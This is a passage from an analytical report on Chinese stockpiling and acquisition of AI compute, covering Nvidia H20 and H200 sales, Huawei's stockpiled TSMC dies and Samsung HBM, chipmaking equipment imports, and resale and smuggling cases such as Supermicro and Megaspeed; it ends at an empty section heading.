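- Nikkei Asia's figure for the rush orders is about one million chips, worth more than $12 billion.
- The Information reported at least $16 billion of orders from Chinese companies in the first three months of 2025.
- Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s in total.

The first two figures are orders and the third is deliveries, and they cover different buyers and periods. Nikkei Asia counted only ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The Information counted those three and others, so its total should be higher, and the two totals overlap. The $18 billion goes back to the H20's launch in 2024. At 0.15 H100e per chip, Epoch AI's 220,000 H100e is about 1.5 million H20s, so $18 billion works out to about $12,000 each. The one million chips in the Nikkei Asia report also work out to $12,000 each.

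Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales between 27 January 2025 and the ban. It said the ban stopped another $2.5 billion of shipments that quarter and would cost it about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. Those three figures add up to $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion in orders.

| H20 sales | Value | Approximate chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered before 27 January 2025 | $13.4 billion | 1.1 million | 165,000 |
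| Delivered from 27 January until the ban | $4.6 billion | 380,000 | 55,000 |
| Ordered or expected, then blocked | $10.5 billion | 875,000 | 130,000 |

The first row subtracts Nvidia's $4.6 billion from Epoch AI's total, so it is less certain than the others.

Chinese companies ordered $16 billion of chips from Nvidia in early 2025 but received only $4.6 billion. That was close to Nvidia's average Chinese revenue of $4.3 billion a quarter, though the chips arrived in 72 days instead of 91. Shilov concluded that purchases had quadrupled because he compared the quarterly average with orders instead of deliveries.

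At the previous year's average pace, 72 days would have brought in about $2.6 billion of H20s. The extra $2 billion bought about 160,000 chips, or 25,000 H100e, a little over 1% of what China added to its stock through 2025. This may overstate the gain from the rush, because H20 sales were already rising during 2024. It may also understate it, because the three companies began to prepare in 2024 and some of the earlier deliveries may have been for the reserve.

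Hoarding is harder to separate from the surge in demand that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. The million chips were roughly a year's supply at the average H20 pace of 87,000 a month, and the companies wanted them by the end of May. If demand had stayed at that pace, buyers would have used about 435,000 chips from January to May and kept the other 565,000 in reserve. If DeepSeek had doubled their needs, they would have used 870,000 and kept 130,000. The reserve was therefore between about an eighth and a little over half of the order. This is a rough calculation because the average pace covers every Chinese buyer, while the order came from three.

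Companies were buying chips both to stockpile them before a ban and to use them. They were preparing for a ban before R1 existed, but Tencent put DeepSeek's model into WeChat in February, and H3C, a large Chinese server maker, warned in the same period that Nvidia chips might run short. Stockpiling can also cause a shortage, but a server maker's customers usually buy machines to use them.

Shortly before the ban became public, the Institute for Progress warned that the pending order was over six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster, with around 200,000 chips. That is true by number of chips, but in H100e the 1.3 million H20s come to 195,000, about one Colossus. They would have been worth more than that for inference, the think tank's main concern.

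The ban lasted about three months. Washington said in July 2025 that it would allow H20 sales again, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying them, so sales barely resumed. An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba told Nikkei Asia after the ban that the companies were calm and had not changed their plans for new data centres. Companies were also looking for chips to use outside China, where the ban did not apply, and smugglers brought more into China. The extra H20s probably equalled weeks of normal supply. With another three and a half months before the ban, Chinese buyers could have received the $10.5 billion of chips they lost, so the lack of notice mattered far more than the rush.

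### H200s in Hong Kong, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under the January 2026 rule, the US government would take up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* (2026). Chinese buyers had to have procedures for screening their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

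Companies applied to send more than 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US Commerce Department approved 879,000, including AMD's MI325X, according to data from a US House committee reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD) were approved to buy 272,000 of these chips, or 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, complained that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies, but the chips had only been approved for sale, and very few had been shipped.

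By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing was now the obstacle and Nvidia had delivered none. In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in all, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as a temporary measure to ease a shortage of training capacity. The same month Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

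The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence allowed up to about 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. That left Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws about 700 watts, so 600,000 of them, with cooling and other equipment, would need about 840 megawatts, compared with Hong Kong's total peak demand of around 10,000 megawatts.

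The stock still grew from the half a million chips reported in August in the Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for approval, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and intermediaries had brought in small quantities by indirect routes.

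An H200 has more and faster memory than an H100 but does the same arithmetic per second, so it counts as one H100 equivalent (H100e). Counted this way, the Hong Kong stock is very large by Chinese standards.

| Quantity | H100e |
|---|---|
| A800s and H800s sold to China | about 160,000 |
| H20s sold to China | about 220,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2025 | about 530,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
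| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| All additions to China's stock, late 2022 to 2025 | about 1.75 million |

The chips in Hong Kong hold more than one and a half times the compute that China bought legally from late 2022 to the end of 2025. They would raise the total compute China added over that period by about a third, but they are only perhaps 1% of the 50 million H100e that the trend implies for the world at the end of 2026.

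This is probably not a Chinese stockpile. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, that would buy about 70,000 to 100,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost at least $15 billion. Most of the Hong Kong chips therefore probably still belonged to Nvidia or its distributors, which would explain why the August headline described Nvidia as stuck.

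Washington's control over the chips depends on who owns them. If Nvidia does, one instruction from Washington could keep them from Chinese customers, and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China and left them out of its sales forecasts. If Chinese companies do, Washington has to rely on licence conditions that it can hardly enforce in a Hong Kong warehouse. In either case, Beijing could add 600,000 H100e to its companies' capacity by changing its mind, as long as the chips stay in Hong Kong and the companies can get enough electricity.

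The delay raised prices in mainland China. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server sold there for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. If a company expects prices to triple after a cut-off, the break-even probability in the earlier example falls from 30% to 7.5%.

### The RTX Pro 5500

Companies that could not get H200s turned to the best Nvidia product they could buy without a licence. According to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), the three companies ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a graphics card for professional workstations, at about $11,400 each, and total Chinese orders exceeded six million.

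The card has 84 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). That is less memory than an H20 has, and it is much slower. An unlicensed card must also stay below a TPP of 4,800, which limits it to about 0.3 H100e. Six million cards would still add up to as much as 1.8 million H100e, slightly more than all the compute China added from late 2022 to the end of 2025.

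Buyers will receive only a small fraction of that number soon. Nvidia indicated it could make at most three million cards worldwide in 2027, and one source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. That would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards, or at most 180,000 H100e. Over the next few months Nvidia would deliver only tens of thousands of cards, about 1% of the orders, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*.

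As in the H20 rush of early 2025, Chinese companies are ordering huge numbers of a chip that Washington could easily restrict next. But these orders are an even worse guide to what the companies need. When a seller rations its product in proportion to orders, customers who expect to get a tenth of what they order tend to order ten times what they need. The orders for six million cards probably reflect a good deal of this padding, along with real demand for inference and some fear of another ban. At the rate Nvidia is delivering the cards, companies will likely install them as they arrive and store few.

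## Stockpiles of chip parts and chipmaking machines

A company that expects a ban can stockpile chip parts or chipmaking machines as well as finished chips. The United States restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 but did not restrict the memory used in them until the end of 2024, so Chinese companies had two more years to stockpile it.

An AI chip has two main parts, which a packaging plant joins together. The die does the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data. Both usually sit on a thin slice of silicon that carries thousands of fine wires between them. A chipmaker that runs out of dies or memory has to stop, however much it has of the other:

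**working chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)**

Packaging yield is the share of chips that still work after assembly.

Chip parts cost much less to stockpile than finished chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 for $1.4 billion, or $200 each. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so its memory costs about $1,600. At an annual holding cost of 30%, storing that memory for a year costs $480. A chipmaker that runs out of memory loses its profit on the whole chip. If that profit were $5,000, for illustration, buying memory a year early would be worthwhile if the chance of a ban were above about 10%.

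### Huawei's dies from TSMC

The 2020 rules barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights found TSMC dies in Huawei hardware it had taken apart. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, and Huawei said it had produced nothing through TSMC since the rules changed, according to The Korea Times (2024).

Huawei used shell companies to order Ascend dies from TSMC. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites government officials who said that TSMC made more than 2 million dies for the Ascend 910B and that Huawei had all of them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts the number above 2.9 million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei paid about $500 million through the company Sophgo, which works out to $170 to $250 per die.

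There is better evidence for where the dies came from than for how many there were. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, along with older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A teardown cannot show how many more dies Huawei has in storage, and the two estimates differ by almost half.

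Even the lower number helped Huawei a lot, because its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, struggled to make such large dies. CSIS estimates that about 80 of them fit on a silicon wafer, and its sources said that only about 20%, or 16 per wafer, came out fully working. At that rate, SMIC would have needed 125,000 wafers to make 2 million good dies. It was processing about 20,000 wafers a month with its 7-nanometre technology, the generation the 910B uses, so the dies from TSMC saved it more than six months of work at full capacity.

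In January 2025 the United States closed this route with the Foundry Rule, which in effect limits advanced chip production at companies like TSMC to approved customers.

### Memory bought before the December 2024 rule

Chinese companies began stockpiling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) almost a year before the United States restricted it. By August 2024, Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been buying extra HBM from Samsung for months, and China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year, according to The Manila Times' *Chinese firms stockpile Samsung HBM chips* (2024). The same month, Bloomberg reported that Washington planned to restrict HBM sales to all of China.

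BIS announced the rule on 2 December, and Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024) gives the compliance date for the HBM controls as 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks directly, 7 million of them in that last month before the deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million. Samsung had plenty to sell because it had failed to win orders from Western AI chip designers.

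### From dies to usable compute

The Ascend 910C has two dies and eight memory stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the chips survive packaging, so each working 910C uses 2.5 dies and 10 stacks on average. It also assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. A 910C counts as about 0.77 H100e.

| Stock | Quantity | Used per working 910C | Working 910Cs | H100e |
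|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies, lower estimate | 2 million | 2.5 | 800,000 | 620,000 |
| TSMC dies, higher estimate | 2.9 million | 2.5 | 1,160,000 | 890,000 |
| Huawei's share of the memory | 10.4 million | 10 | 1,040,000 | 800,000 |

CSIS's sources put packaging yield at about 75%, which would lower every result by 6%.

If Huawei had 2.9 million dies, memory limited how many chips it could make from the start. If it had 2 million, it would have run out of dies with 2.4 million HBM stacks left over. But SMIC could make the 600,000 dies needed to use those stacks from 37,500 wafers, less than two months of its 7-nanometre output in early 2025. Memory therefore becomes the limit on either estimate, since no Chinese company was yet making much HBM. The older 910B doesn't change this, because it also uses four stacks per die.

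China's requests in trade talks support the same conclusion. Patel and colleagues note that China asked the US to relax its limits on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

The memory Huawei bought was enough for about 800,000 H100e, roughly twice the 380,000 H100e that China bought legally as finished Nvidia chips from late 2022 to 2025. More than half of that memory came from the last month of sales, December 2024, if Huawei got 80% of the 7 million stacks Samsung shipped that month. Huawei's share would have been enough for 560,000 working 910Cs, or 430,000 H100e. A month of extra H20 sales came to about 13,000 H100e. A month's notice did far more damage for memory because Samsung had millions of stacks ready to ship.

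CSIS calls the delay between the leak and the rule an egregious failure, and these numbers support that judgement. Still, an immediate ban would probably have prevented less than 430,000 H100e, since Huawei would have replaced some of the memory by smuggling.

### Chipmaking machines

A die or memory stack goes into one chip, while a chipmaking machine can process wafers for many years. The December 2024 rules also restricted more of these machines, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains, but Chinese factories had been stocking up since at least 2023.

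The main suppliers of chipmaking machines are in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which introduced their export restrictions at different times. Patel and colleagues say that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt American restrictions about six months later, or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to order years' worth of equipment. In June and July 2023, around the time Japan's restrictions took effect, China imported nearly $5 billion of chipmaking machines, 70% more than a year earlier, according to AleksandarK's *China Ramps Up Semiconductor Imports Ahead of Export Restrictions*.

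The biggest jump was in lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers. The Dutch government announced its rules in June 2023 and began requiring licences in September, but the lithography company ASML could use its existing licences until the end of the year, according to TechNode's *China's chip-making equipment imports from the Netherlands surge tenfold in value* (2023). TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023) reports that China's share of ASML's sales rose from 24% to 46% in a single quarter. In December, Chinese imports of Dutch lithography equipment reached $1.1 billion, almost 1,000% more than a year earlier, according to The Edge Singapore.

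ASML took about 18 months to deliver a machine in 2023, so Chinese buyers had placed their orders for the machines that arrived in the last quarter by the middle of 2022, about a year before the Dutch announcement. They could not have placed those orders in response to the Dutch rule, but they may have been preparing for restrictions in general. The deadline also gave ASML a reason to ship on time.

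Imports also stayed high after the deadline. China bought 32 lithography systems in January and February 2024, down 45% from the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket*. Because that compares two months with three, the monthly rate fell by less than a fifth. Imports of all chipmaking equipment rose to $25.9 billion from January to July 2024, from $18 billion in the same months of 2023, according to Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar*. Some of this was stockpiling before further US rules, and some was ordinary expansion by factories making older kinds of chips.

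As with chip parts, the scarcest type of machine limits how much a stockpile can produce. By December 2024 SMIC had enough advanced lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month at two plants, about half of them at the plant that makes 7-nanometre chips. But that plant processed only about 20,000 wafers a month because SMIC was short of American machines for etching, coating and inspecting wafers.

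CSIS's sources said that two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and a Huawei factory in Dongguan had bought those machines legally. SiEn and Pensun had told the American sellers that they would make only less advanced chips, and some of their machines had never been used. SMIC acquired the equipment between late 2024 and early 2025 and expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. The account relies on anonymous sources, but Patel and colleagues separately estimated SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by that date.

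If SMIC used the extra 30,000 wafers a month only for Ascend dies, at 16 good dies each, it would make 480,000 dies a month. That is enough for 192,000 working 910Cs, or about 150,000 H100e, every month for as long as the machines run. Making these chips would also take 1.9 million memory stacks a month, which would use up Huawei's original stock of 10.4 million in less than six months. SMIC also makes phone chips, so it would not use all its capacity this way, but the machines will matter long after the memory runs out because they can keep making dies.

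According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, also bought years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected the United States to restrict its purchases. The United States had still not done so by September 2025. Huawei's stock of foreign memory has given CXMT time to start using those machines.

Chipmaking machines need maintenance and replacement parts, so a government can still put pressure on factories that already have the machines by restricting spare parts. But factories can stockpile parts too, and some suppliers face no such restrictions. Patel and colleagues give the example of VAT Group, a Swiss company that makes chambers for these machines.

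### What remains in 2026

Huawei has used most of its stockpiled memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from the stock by the end of 2025. At 80% packaging yield, these chips took 1.5 million and 6.1 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million of the original 10.4 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled memory covered some of the 2025 production, which saved enough of the stock for another 150,000 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stock during 2026.

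Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026. The H100e figures below are Epoch's chip counts multiplied by about 0.77 for the 910C and 0.5 for the newer Ascend 950.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Stock bought by the end of 2024 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
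| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |

The total is about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000. Old stock therefore provides a little under 40% of Huawei's compute output in 2026. Without the smuggled memory that extended that stock, the share would be about a quarter.

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei could not make a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate is well above a million because Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory. Chips with HBM come to 750,000, so the prediction holds for them, even though some use smuggled memory. The 950PR reads data at half the speed of the 910C, so it is best at processing a user's prompt during inference and much less suited to writing the answer.

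The ban has limited Huawei's chip output more as the stock has run down. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million chips in 2025 instead of 805,000, so the ban was cutting its potential output by about 31%. For 2026, they estimated that it could make more than 5 million 910Cs with unlimited HBM, or about 3.9 million H100e, which would raise the cut to about 77%. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that SMIC would use all its advanced capacity for Ascend chips.

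Huawei is also replacing TSMC's dies with SMIC's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* noted that Huawei's 2026 roadmap showed a chip less powerful than its best one in 2025, and suggested that SMIC's limits might be the reason. Epoch AI gives a similar but more specific explanation, that Huawei cut the area of each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

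A common formula shows how much this helps:

**share of good dies = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)**

If 20% of the larger dies are good, SMIC's wafers have about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, about 38% of the smaller dies would be good. A wafer would hold about 130 smaller dies, compared with 80 larger ones, so it would yield about 50 good dies instead of 16. Each Ascend 950 uses two dies, so one wafer would provide 25 chips, or about 12 H100e, compared with 6 H100e from a wafer of 910C dies. The smaller die halves the number of wafers needed for the same compute, but customers have to install and power more chips.

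Chinese HBM won't replace the stock quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Using those figures, Epoch AI estimates that by 2028 Huawei could make about a million H100e a year from Chinese HBM alone. That is slightly more than Huawei is making in 2026, partly by using old stock and slower memory, and about 1% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

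### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

The finished chips are now in use in large data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated each building's power from its cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips it could have installed. They concluded that three buildings were running about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000.

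At 10 HBM stacks per working chip, the 910Cs alone would have used about a million stacks, a tenth of Huawei's stock. The study does not prove that the 910Cs contain foreign parts, because satellite images cannot show which memory a chip uses. But nearly all the HBM available to Huawei when it made them was foreign.

The dies and memory that Huawei stockpiled kept its AI chip business going for about two years, but they did not give it enough compute to match one leading American data centre. Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Together they would provide about 690,000 H100e, roughly 60% of the compute of Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2.

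The next stage at Horinger is expected to deliver less computing power per megawatt because it relies on domestic parts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that a new building with Ascend 950 chips will open in early 2028, adding 37,000 H100e and 135 megawatts. That is about 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with 480 in the buildings already running. The gap is smaller for inference, because the 950DT reads memory about a quarter faster than the 910C.

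Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. DeepSeek is planning a one-gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei could not fill such an order from its inventory, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. If the new Horinger building is a guide, a gigawatt would power about 560,000 Ascend 950s, more than a third of the chips Huawei expects to make in 2026.

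## Resale markets and diversion

Chinese companies that cannot get enough chips from Huawei, or a licence for Nvidia's best ones, can still buy chips on the resale market. Some of these resales are legal, while others divert chips to a forbidden buyer or country. Outsiders often cannot tell which are legal, because few people track chips after the first sale.

### From the maker to a second owner

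Nvidia sells many of its chips to server builders such as Supermicro and Dell, which usually fit eight of them into a server. The builder or a distributor sells the server to its first owner, often a cloud company. If that owner later sells it, a broker may find the buyer. US export rules still apply to a controlled chip at each of these sales, even outside the United States, but the records become less complete.

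| Holder | What the holder records | Who must check the next buyer | Where the trail can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Serial numbers and direct customers | The maker, if it exports | Its customer resells the chip |
| Server builder | Which chips are in which server, and the delivery address | The builder, if it exports | The buyer is a front company |
| Distributor | Invoices and shipping papers | The distributor, if it exports | Someone forges the papers |
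| First owner | Its own inventory | The owner, if it sells abroad | Nobody routinely counts the chips after delivery |
| Broker | Often only a contract | The broker in principle, but seldom in practice | The broker works where the sale is legal |
| Second owner | Whatever it chooses | Nobody until the next sale | The chip runs without the maker's help |

BIS requires exporters to trace a chip's final user. But enforcement has gaps, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a fact sheet from a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Exporters rely heavily on documents that the buyer supplies, which a smuggler can fake. A seller's own staff may also help smugglers. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over exports to China of the B300, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over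 illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. The accused reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, and allegedly helped forge documents, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

Nvidia also visits some customers. According to Epoch AI, a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company, and the order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. A smuggler can avoid such a visit by splitting the order into smaller ones.

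A sale inside the United States is not an export, so it usually needs no licence. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November 2026 that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers had Chinese owners. Those owners can benefit from the chips even if the chips stay in California.

### The lawful second-hand trade

Companies that move to newer chips often sell their old ones to buyers who don't need the latest model. In July 2026 Compute Exchange, an American marketplace for rented computing capacity, opened a second marketplace for used and refurbished chips, mainly H100s and A100s. Buyers submit a request, and the company matches them with a supplier and helps with shipping and payment. Requests have ranged from hundreds of chips to tens of thousands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100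 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

Those are requests, and the company has not said how many became sales or at what price. Used chips cost substantially less than new ones. For comparison, H100s were valued at about $25,000 each, at the server builder's price, in two of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected.

The larger requests matter for compute governance because ten thousand H100s are enough for a training run above the European Union's threshold, and a developer could assemble such a cluster entirely from second-hand chips. The maker's delivery records would still list the first owners. Resale also keeps old chips in use, so a cloud company that sells its A100s reduces its own stock but not the world's.

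### The grey market in China

The grey market is trade outside the maker's authorised sales channels. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so vendors can advertise openly. Epoch AI summarises reporting from 2024, in which the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11.

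Many vendors had only dozens of chips a month. One told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described one order of 2,000. A few sellers were far bigger. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking the H20, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled nearly $400 million of it.

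Mark-ups varied widely. A broker known as Mike sold 4,800 chips for $230 million, 28% more than the server builder's price of $180 million. Another broker, Leslie Zhou, sold about 2,000 chips worth $50 million for $103 million, more than double their value.

Prices have risen steeply since then, most of all for the B300. The Next Web (2026) reports a US list price of about $550,000 for an eight-chip B300 server.

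| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Compared with the US price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan ($570,000) | About the same |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | Nearly double |
| Early November 2026 | About $2.8 million | About five times |
| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Five to six times |

The November figures are asking prices reported by Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* and Ferreira (2026) in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, so buyers may have paid less. But they fit a separate AsiaOne report that servers with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, cost more than 20 million yuan at the end of October.

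In late 2025, the US ban added almost nothing to the price of a B300 server in China, which suggests smugglers were meeting most of the demand at that price. Industry sources attributed the price rise by April partly to a smuggling crackdown and partly to strong demand, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

American enforcement cannot be the whole explanation, because H200 servers also tripled in price in the year to October 2026, and by then Beijing was mostly responsible for keeping those chips out of China. When demand is growing and both governments limit supply, the price cannot show how much of the shortage American enforcement causes.

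The Standard's sources also said that many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware directly because they fear US sanctions. These companies can instead rent servers from smaller firms that own them. An investigator who found the second owner would still have to find the user.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for most of the smuggling that prosecutors and reporters have alleged. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server builder Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China, in a scheme that began around October 2023. The three were co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan-based sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e.

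Prosecutors allege that the servers went first to a company that had no room to store or use them all, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. They give a figure only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million of servers reached China.

According to prosecutors, Sun helped set out dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department inspector after the real servers had already gone to China. Checking each chip's serial number against the seller's records would probably catch this kind of fraud, which an inspector who only counts boxes can miss.

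Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but no court has yet tested the $2.5 billion figure.

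The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is weaker. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The roughly 50,000 chips not accounted for would be about 111,000 H100e. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

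A gap between imports and installed chips can have innocent causes, such as an unfinished building. Megaspeed's gap was 50,000 chips, or 37% of its imports. Worldwide, 20% to 40% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running, though this figure is not quite comparable because it can include chips already at a site. Still, 50,000 chips is a lot for one company to have in transit, and nobody has publicly accounted for them.

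The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) published a timeline of the case. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

On 23 November BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) linked the move to the scandal over Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). The listing blocks new purchases but does not recover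 any chips, and it came seventeen months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

Most other cases are smaller. US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had taken out of servers overseas and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

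Public records show only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. The chips were often a small part of much larger contracts, and the suppliers were often regional resellers that Nvidia had not authorised. For example, a state-owned telecoms institute bought four A100s for a communications platform more than three years after the ban on that chip.

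C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 per chip, that is about 540 chips, less than 1% of the number in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. They are better evidence of the routes than of the volume, and they suggest that military-linked institutions can easily buy the few chips they need. C4ADS's third finding concerns Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

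### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute

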